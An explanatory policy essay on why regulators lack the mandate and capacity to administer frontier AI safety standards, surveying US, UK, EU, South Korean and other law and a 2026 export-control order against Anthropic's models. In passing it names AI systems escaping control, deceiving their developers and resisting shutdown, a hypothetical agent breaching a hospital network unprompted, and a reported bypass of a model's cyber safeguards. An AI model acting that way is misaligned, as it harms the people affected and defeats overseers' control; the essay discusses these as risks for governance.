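# Why most regulators in developed countries cannot yet administer AI safety standards, and what new bodies could

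## What does it take to administer AI safety standards?

An AI safety standard is a requirement for how a developer must assess, test, secure or limit an AI model, worded so that someone else can check compliance. Administering it means finding the companies it binds, getting information from them, examining their models, deciding whether they comply and acting if they do not. Bank supervisors, medicines agencies and nuclear inspectorates routinely do the equivalent in their own industries. Most governments have no body that does all of this for the most capable AI models.

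Those models, known as frontier models, are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Lawmakers need a measurable proxy for capability, and they have mostly chosen the computing power used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 and also lets the European Commission designate models below it. A model between the two thresholds is therefore subject to extra duties in Europe but to none under SB 53.

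AI safety standards address large, rare risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

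### Mandate and capacity

A body that administers standards needs a mandate, meaning the powers and duties that the law gives it, including whom it may regulate and what it may order. It also needs capacity, which includes staff, skills, money, computing power and access to the models. Without capacity, it cannot evaluate the documents it receives and has to rely on the company's claims. A body that has capacity but no mandate may find a dangerous flaw, but it can only ask the developer to fix it. The mandate can also provide part of the capacity, because a statute can guarantee access that the body would otherwise have to negotiate for.

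Some evidence suggests that governments acquire the mandate first. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, examined 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, using public documents up to the end of August 2026. More than half had relatively stable arrangements for laws and policies, and for dedicated regulatory mechanisms. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety auditing, about a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controlling how developers deploy risky models. Spotting and monitoring risk signals was an exception to this pattern, as two-thirds of the countries did well on it. Relying on public documents may also exaggerate the gap, because they show laws more readily than technical teams.

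What adequate capacity would look like on paper is the subject of one criterion in a scoring scheme published in August 2026. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose marking national policy from 1 to 5 on four aspects of "institutional capacity and authority":

- whether a dedicated body exists with a clear AI mandate;
- whether it has independence and legal authority, such as powers to investigate and fine;
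- whether it has resources and expertise;
- whether formal machinery coordinates it with other agencies.

To get full marks for resources, a policy must provide substantial, ring-fenced, long-term funding, specify the expertise needed, and include plans to recruit, train and keep staff. A policy whose resources do not match its mandate gets a 3.

The scheme is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. By default it weights the four aspects equally, so a body with top marks for mandate, authority and coordination but the lowest mark for resources would still score 4 out of 5, even though in practice a regulator without staff cannot use its powers. Prabhakar and colleagues say they score what a policy provides on paper, not whether enforcement succeeds, and they leave scoring complete national portfolios to later work.

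### The tasks, in order

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early account of what such regulation would involve, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) named three building blocks: processes for setting standards, ways to give regulators visibility into development, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. For compliance, they considered voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with power to investigate and fine, and licences for deploying or even developing a model. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 but might become warranted later. Some of the authors worked at companies that build these models, and in a shorter summary Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion of bias for that reason "healthy". They left open whether the United States needed a new regulatory body.

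Much of the later debate still uses those three blocks, but they are too broad to use for staffing an office. They break down into eight tasks that officials would do.

| Task | Legal power | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | To make rules, or to adopt a text that others draft | Knowledge of test methods; drafting requirements that someone can check |
| Identify who is covered | To require registration and figures on computing power and revenue | Estimating training compute; tracing corporate groups |
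| Obtain information | To compel documents and regular reports; to protect whistleblowers | Knowing what to ask for; keeping secrets secure |
| Test or inspect | To enter premises, question staff and use the model itself | Drawing out hidden capabilities; security testing; weapons and cyber expertise |
| Judge the result | To make a binding finding, or to grant or refuse a licence | Weighing incomplete evidence against a stated limit |
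| Order a remedy | To require a fix, restrict use, withdraw a model or issue a stop order | Knowing which fix would work, and deciding quickly |
| Penalise | To fine, name publicly, revoke a licence or go to court | Litigation and the handling of evidence |
| Learn from incidents | To require reports, investigate causes and revise the standard | Forensic analysis; comparing cases across companies |

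Writing the standard is hard. The EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the riskiest models, but CeSIA points out that this phrase doesn't settle what level is adequate, what counts as the model's physical infrastructure, or what evidence would prove that the model and its infrastructure are secure. California's SB 53 instead requires each large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, including its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The state can then check whether a company kept the commitments it chose for itself.

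There is a reasonable case for leaving the detail to developers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that, because much of the expertise is in private industry, regulators should make companies responsible for devising good practice while building up expertise of their own. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that developers have more information and get it earlier, and that some of their tacit knowledge may be hard to convey even if they are required to share it. But a looser standard moves work from the first task to the fifth. An official can check a number against a precise rule, but applying a broad principle means judging whether a company's long argument for its model's safety is sound, which takes people who could have written the argument themselves.

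The tasks also depend on one another in sequence, so an early failure can block the later ones. A regulator can send a compulsory request only to a company it knows about, for a system it knows exists. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe this problem as circular because the regulator needs facts such as training compute and capabilities to establish jurisdiction, but cannot compel the company to disclose them until it has jurisdiction. Users, journalists and rivals expose products that are on sale, but not models that stay inside the company.

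### One model, from training to incident

Suppose that a company with revenue above $500 million starts training a model in January and plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations.

The company counts as a frontier developer under SB 53 from the first day of training, because the definition covers anyone who has begun such a training run and intends to cross the compute threshold. Officials may not know this because, as Kwon and Casper point out, California has no register of covered developers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. At this stage an overseer should be able to demand notice of the run, an estimate of its size and a plan for protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would copy. It needs someone who can check the compute figure,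 which in California includes later fine-tuning, and interpret tests on a partly trained model. It also needs the power to order better security before training continues, because the weights can be stolen well before release.

Training ends in May, and the company's engineers start using the model on their own code and experiments, though customers will not get it until September. In some respects these months are the riskiest. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they may let an internal model change experimental code or launch training runs, according to Kwon and Casper. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The office gets no underlying test data and cannot independently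 verify the summary.

Say the company assesses the model in May, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to other internal systems throughout June. By July the engineers are working with a substantially different system, yet each change was too small to meet the company's own definition of a substantial modification. To catch and correct this, the overseer would have to demand the raw results and a current list of the model's permissions, understand how small changes add up, and be able to order the company to withdraw permissions or pause internal use. European law comes closer. Kwon and Casper think most internal use probably falls within the AI Act, but nobody has tested the point, and the company must file detailed reports on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market. A bill before the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials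 request code, data and weights, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only to models that leave the developer's custody.

The company releases the model in September. SB 53 requires it to publish a report by the time of release, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it keeps the full version for five years. It does not need anyone's approval to release the model. An overseer that wanted to check the report's claims would have to demand access to the model before release and time to test it, because a model may have abilities that appear only under skilled prompting. Anderljung and colleagues called this work an "art" and warned that shallow testing can create false assurance. If the results were bad, the overseer would need the power to order a delay, stronger safeguards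 or a release to fewer users.

In November a customer's AI agent, running on the model, breaks into a hospital network without human direction and wipes records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is a few million dollars. On a plain reading of SB 53, the company has nothing to report, because the Act's "critical safety incidents" involve death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, or a model that deceives its own developer in ways that show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Near misses like this one are the events from which a regulator could learn with the least harm.

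If patients had been harmed because the model got out of control, California's SB 53 would require the company to report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives were still in danger. New York's general limit is 72 hours. The overseer would then need to demand logs and the exact version of the model involved, and to understand whether the fault lay in the model, its safeguards or the customer's tools. Remedies differ widely by jurisdiction. Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that authorities under the EU AI Act can require corrective action, restrict, withdraw or recall a model or system, and impose fines, depending on the provision. In some circumstances they can also ask third parties to cut off the software interfaces through which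 customers reach it. Finally, the overseer would need to revise the standard so that other developers test for the same failure before their next release.

### Four kinds of body

No single organisation has to do all eight tasks, and at present hardly any try to. Standards writers only draft the requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, wrote an AI risk management framework that companies follow voluntarily.

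Testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI), examine models and share what they find. They usually have no power to give developers orders.

A supervisor has the legal power to compel information, make findings, order remedies and punish. The main current example is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. It can also run evaluations itself. California has divided the job between two offices that don't specialize in AI: an emergency-management office, which collects the reports, and the Attorney General, who enforces the penalties.

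A private assessor, paid by fee or grant, checks a company's claims as an accountant audits its books. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and several of them work for organisations that test or certify AI systems. They want auditors to have access to non-public records and staff, and to examine the whole company, including internal use, information security and how managers make safety decisions. They define four levels of confidence that an audit can give. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, which requires deeper access and relies less on the company's statements, is a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the fourth.

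An assessor has only the powers that its contract or a statute gives it, and it may depend for its income on the company it is judging. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest. They propose rules to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and looking for other ways to pay auditors. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit US public companies. This body could strip a poor auditor of accreditation, and government would have final approval of its standards.

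## Why do existing laws rarely reach the companies that build frontier models?

Most governments already have regulators for banks, medicines, broadcasting and personal data, and those without an AI regulator usually leave each one to handle AI in its own field. These regulators have inspectors, legal powers and long experience with the firms they supervise. But those firms mostly use frontier models, and the regulators seldom have authority over the companies that train the models.

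### A bank with a faulty model

Suppose a bank buys access to a frontier model from an American developer and uses it to screen payments for signs of money laundering. The developer updates the model, and the new version clears payments the old one would have flagged. The bank's supervisor discovers this in a routine review.

Powers vary by country, but a typical supervisor can demand the bank's records, question its managers, fine it, and order it to stop relying on the model and bring back human reviewers. It can also require the bank's contracts to let auditors check its suppliers and, in the worst case, withdraw the bank's licence. It generally cannot order the developer to repair the model, hand over its safety tests or withdraw the update from other customers, so a hospital or a law firm may keep using the same faulty version.

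The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 are partial exceptions. They let authorities directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system, and a model developer could in principle become one. But because these laws protect the continuity and security of financial services, they give officials grounds to ask whether banks could keep working if the model failed, but not whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

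One reason is that banking regulators supervise companies with a banking licence, and the developer doesn't have one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which examines AI rules in places that host no frontier developer, found the same limit in other sectors. It counted 97 provisions in documents written for a single sector, such as finance, health or elections. Of these, 25 apply to companies that provide AI, and only four of the 25 concern evaluating the model itself. Three of the four are in Singapore and one is in Britain, and none of them is enforceable.

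Sector law also governs how people use a model, but many of the worst risks come from what the model can do. A banking supervisor checks whether a bank catches money launderers. A model that does this well might also be able to write malware, but banking law doesn't make that the supervisor's concern. Of the 127 AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 forbid a use, 13 forbid a harmful outcome and only 24 forbid a capability.

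Officials can test a model for a capability before release, but nobody can break a rule about use until the model is in use. Even bank supervisors, who try to prevent failures rather than wait to punish them, start work on a model only when a bank buys it, when it is already on the market.

Finally, a sector regulator's reporting rules apply only to specified events. A bank has to report a suspicious payment, a leak of personal data or a serious outage. If its staff found that an AI model would explain how to disable a power grid, the bank might not have to report it. Schwab and colleagues point out that such an incident may trigger no reporting duty, however severe the consequences. Regulators can adapt these rules to AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion, and India's computer emergency team includes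 AI-assisted exploitation among the events that firms must report within six hours. But both changes concern fraud and hacking, which these reporting systems already covered.

Some economy-wide laws do reach developers. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. However, the authority acted on grounds of privacy and child protection, and it would have had no such grounds against a model that handled personal data lawfully but could help someone build a weapon.

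### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Canada and Australia. It included only jurisdictions where no home company had trained a model at or above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but outside estimates put both companies' models below that threshold.

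Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for statutes, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills dealing with general-purpose AI (GPAI), the EU's term for models that can perform many different tasks, and found 101 such documents. From these they extracted every section on any of four subjects:

- assessing large-scale risks;
- evaluating models, or verifying claims about them;
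- prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

For each section, the researchers recorded details including who bears the duty, whether the text is binding and what happens if someone ignores it. An AI model helped to extract and code about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original. When a full search for one of the four subjects found nothing, they recorded an absence. The final count was 382 provisions and 205 absences, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

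Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil has 18, which concern crime, the courts and elections. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Evaluation is the subject closest to a safety standard, and only six of the 136 provisions on it are binding. Two of those six place a duty on the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korean law. Ninety of the 136 allow or require organisations to assess themselves, and most of the texts that call for a test do not define what counts as passing.

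The 101 documents name 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Governments created 31 of them for AI, and the rest are older. The largest groups are ministries and departments (53) and sector regulators (33). Schwab and colleagues class nine bodies as dedicated AI regulators, but five of them have no enforcement powers: UK AISI and its counterparts in Canada, Germany, India and Australia.

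Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI have enforcement powers. One is the EU AI Office, and two are in the UAE, which set up a federal authority in June 2026. The fourth is an AI commissioner's office that a Kenyan bill would create but that does not exist yet. Nearly half of all 144 bodies have some enforcement powers, but almost all of those are older institutions with authority over banks, broadcasters or other familiar firms.

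The 22% figure is not a global estimate, because the researchers chose the jurisdictions for their variety and for the languages the team could read. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which they acknowledge makes the EU look more complete. They left out defence and national security law, where some governments may have powers they do not publish. They also left out most laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as general liability law, which may make a developer pay after an injury but gives no official a safety standard to administer. They recorded each body's legal powers but not whether it has the staff or money to use them, which probably makes the bodies look stronger than they are.

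### The United Kingdom

Sixteen British documents contain 44 of the provisions, and twelve of the 44 are binding. All twelve are in either the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates online services, or the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Schwab and colleagues found that none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. UK AISI has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

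MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same conclusion in November 2026. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that officials will see a model before release, that they will hear about incidents, or that any action will follow when UK AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It lists ten gaps, including the absence of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and any power to restrict or halt deployment. Its proposals include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

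Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, there is still no such law.

In October 2026 the British government seemed to be moving towards legal powers over AI developers. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own technology. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, quoted Narayan as saying "We will legislate wherever necessary." It also announced that the government would look at the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential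 services such as hospitals and utilities. Later that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had tabled a new clause for that bill. According to Smith, the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. That would be a real power over developers, though it would be part of a cybersecurity law.

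By December ministers were putting international agreement first. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that nations must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common standards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies before introducing dedicated legislation at home. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. Reynolds said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty because Britain might then lose access to the best models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country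 could pass'*, also cites a report in *The Guardian* that officials fear UK AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created.

Reynolds has a point about leverage, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. But the argument holds only if companies would rather give up British customers than submit to a test, which is far from obvious. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The officials' worry about UK AISI also counts against the present arrangement, because if companies can end the institute's early access over a new law they dislike, its testing depends on their goodwill.

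### South Korea

South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the mapping that has written its own binding duties for model developers; France and Germany have them through EU law. The duties come from the AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, and from a decree that fills in the details. Together, the Act and the decree define a class of models, set a threshold of computing power, and require companies to assess and manage risks.

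A model enters the most heavily regulated class only if its training used at least 10^26 operations, it is state of the art, and it passes a test of how severe its effects could be. The EU's lower threshold creates only a presumption, which the company can try to rebut.

No South Korean company had trained a model of that size by July 2026 under the mapping's selection rule, so for now the duties tied to the threshold can bind only foreign developers. The Act covers conduct abroad that affects South Korean users and requires larger foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country.

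South Korea left enforcement of the Act to an existing body, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also promotes the country's technology industry. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), too little to matter to any frontier developer. When the Act took effect, the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so none were due before January 2027. An order to stop or correct a violation is a greater threat to a foreign developer, if the ministry is willing to issue one and can judge the model well enough to defend it.

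The Act's content also has gaps. It refers to harms to infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but does not name loss of control, or help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, among the risks that companies must assess. It also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector. Under these, financial companies should immediately tell their supervisor about an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk, but there is no penalty if they don't. If the bank with the faulty model were in Seoul, its supervisor might expect to hear from the bank, but the developer would have no duty under the Act to report anything. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a draft notice, for operators above the threshold, that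 may close part of this gap.

### Japan, Australia and Canada

None of Japan's 25 provisions in the mapping is in binding law. Its 2025 AI Promotion Act sets national policy and carries no penalties for companies. The government relies on guidance and on its own purchasing. A 2026 guideline has ministries that buy generative AI use check sheets before a system goes into use and again after any major update to the model. These demands formally apply only to companies that sell to the government.

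Japanese ministry guidance may carry more weight in practice than its formal status suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand such guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited the screening of telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds, where the government issued guidance that named no company, but everyone knew which one it meant.

Australia has 45 provisions, the most outside the EU, but the binding ones apply only to particular sectors. A 2024 online safety standard comes closest to regulating models themselves, since it defines general-purpose AI, but its duties fall on whoever supplies an internet service. The most searching questions are in a 2026 framework from the state of New South Wales, which requires public agencies to consider whether a system resists being shut down, deceives people or tries to preserve itself. An AI safety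 inspector would ask the same questions, but these agencies ask them about systems they want to use, and their only power over the developer is to decline to buy.

Canada is building expertise in AI safety without adding legal powers over companies. The government promised in its 2026 national strategy to expand the country's safety institute, and the national research council has advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. Neither step obliges companies to do anything, and Canadian law does not require them to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to commercialise the technology.

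### Can guidance and purchasing replace a mandate?

The Japanese case raises an objection to counting binding provisions at all, since a government may not need a statute if companies obey guidance. Other countries offer some support for this. The UAE's central bank issued a guidance note in 2026 that is not formally binding, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. Chile's consumer agency only recommended that businesses disclose their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert on the country's regulation. The expert also argued that sector authorities can keep up with the technology better than a legislature can, but accepted that relying on them is less democratic.

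Guidance seems to work best in finance. Schwab and colleagues judged 15 of the 21 financial provisions to be enforceable in practice, although none is in a statute. A supervisor already has the banks on its register and talks to them regularly, so a bank that ignores a guidance note can expect questions at the next meeting. Issuing guidance is also much quicker than passing a law.

But the supervisor's letter is effective because the supervisor has a mandate. The UAE bank complies to protect a licence that the central bank can revoke, and the developer of its model has no such licence. Banks can pass some of the pressure on through their contracts. Under the guidance note, they arrange for outside experts to review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. These reviews are useful, but they cover only security and only suppliers to banks. Across all sectors, the mapping found 181 recommendations,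 and only 32 have the backing of a body with enforcement powers that obliges firms to comply or explain themselves.

Government purchasing is more likely to reach developers, because many of them want to sell to governments. A ministry can refuse to buy a model until the company provides test results, and it needs no new law to do so. But this power covers only the product for sale, not models that the company is still training or using only in-house. A company that finds the terms too demanding can also sell to someone else.

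The Chilean example is encouraging, but whether a chatbot identifies itself as one is easy for any customer to check. Outsiders cannot see whether a developer tested its model properly for help with weapons. The evidence that guidance works is also limited. The Japanese and Chilean accounts come from a handful of interviews, and the mapping recorded the contents of documents, not what companies do. Canada is a more direct test because no licence or contract backs its voluntary code. According to the Canadian expert, the code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

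## What can US agencies require of AI developers?

Congress has never given a federal agency specific authority over the safety of frontier AI models. Agencies have to rely on older laws on fraud, dangerous products and foreign trade, which Congress wrote for other purposes. US agencies should otherwise be better placed than any others to regulate AI developers, because most of the companies that Britain, Japan and Canada want to regulate are American.

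### Consumer and product law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices that covers most of the economy. A company deceives its customers if, for example, it advertises safety tests that it never ran. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Unlike a bank supervisor, the FTC can act directly against a model developer. It can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, asking how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

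The FTC could probably obtain a developer's safety tests before a release, but acting on them would be much harder. A company that has made no promises about an unreleased model has not deceived anyone, and to block the release as unfair, the FTC would have to persuade a judge that the release was likely to injure consumers. The law allows an injunction against a violation that is about to happen, but the FTC's past cases mostly concern things like hidden charges and careless handling of data, which are very different from a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It has become less willing to bring AI cases, too. In December 2025 it cancelled its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order burdened innovation.

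Some product regulators can block a sale in advance. The Food and Drug Administration must clear or approve many medical devices before they are sold, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. Their authority depends on what the product is for. A developer that sells a general-purpose model and makes no medical claims for it is generally not selling a medical device, even if doctors use it for diagnosis. These agencies can require tests of a model built into a heart monitor or an autopilot, but not of the same model when the public uses it as a chatbot.

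### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. The department's 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026 the government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements let officials test models before release, but companies can decline to sign or ignore the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

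President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial readiness, to make developers of the largest AI models report their safety test results to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A later president could try again if Congress keeps renewing the Act, but no court has ruled on whether the Act allows such a requirement.

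### Why old statutes are hard to stretch

In 2024 the Supreme Court made it harder for agencies to defend creative readings of old laws. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 case, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, and they still respect a choice that Congress left to the agency.

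Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. The Court was especially suspicious of an agency that claims to find a sweeping new power in an old and little-used provision.

If the FTC declared that releasing a frontier model without a government-approved test was an unfair practice, both rulings would count against it. Under *Chevron*, the agency's lawyers could have argued that "unfair" is vague and that their reading was reasonable. Now a judge would interpret the word independently, and the developer would argue that Congress did not create a licensing system for one of the country's largest industries in a phrase from 1938. The developer would probably win. Congress could still pass a statute that plainly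 gave an agency power to block a model, which would satisfy both rulings.

Export control law gives officials more discretion. Congress exempted it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies usually sue agencies. Officials can therefore impose controls without public consultation, and courts have fewer grounds for reviewing those controls. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

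### The order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sensitive goods, software and technical information need an export licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that until 2026 BIS had applied these rules to AI almost entirely by restricting chip sales.

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for the general public with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A smaller group of customers had Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere, including in the company's own offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone, including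 Americans. This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it immediately needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. BIS had sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

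Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found problems with both provisions Lutnick had cited. The first regulates military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country and identified no such use. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits the order better, but it does not settle whether using a model is an export.

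Export controls may not cover a foreign customer who queries a model over the internet while its weights stay on servers in the United States. Giving a foreigner controlled technology on American soil can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the company releases the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The Commerce Department's best counterargument is that a rival can use distillation, asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules exclude finished programs from the definition of a deemed export.

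Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and judged its authority plausible, because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled cyber tool. On that theory officials could restrict those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use they would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. Rozenshtein also pointed out that export controls had not traditionally covered remote use, which was why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

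Lawfare reported that a startup called Legion LegalTech sued the government in late June. After *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to accept the department's definition of "release", and a blanket ban on foreign users looks hard to defend under any ordinary meaning of the word.

### Who decided, and on what evidence

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the decision to a researcher at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the flaw could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

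Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. This exposed minor, already known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Another reported motive was fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but that account came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

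Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on a risk evaluation, and that this kind of assessment was CAISI's work (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

Transformer gives a different account. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but its findings had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a contest among Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Outsiders have no good way to check Kessler's version, because in June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

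Critics were more suspicious because the order targeted Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms against using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the June order. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the government imposed no similar control on GPT-5.5 and that any future administration can now use the same tool against a company it dislikes. In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

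*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) offers a better defence of the government than its officials did. Nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive, and Hoefer notes that the government has never published which test results lead to which restrictions.

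Officials need a power they can use the same day they receive a credible warning. Export law gave them one, but it applies only to foreigners. Commerce could not have used it to order Anthropic to repair the safeguard or stop serving Americans, so a company able to verify nationality could have kept selling the same flawed model to criminals in the United States.

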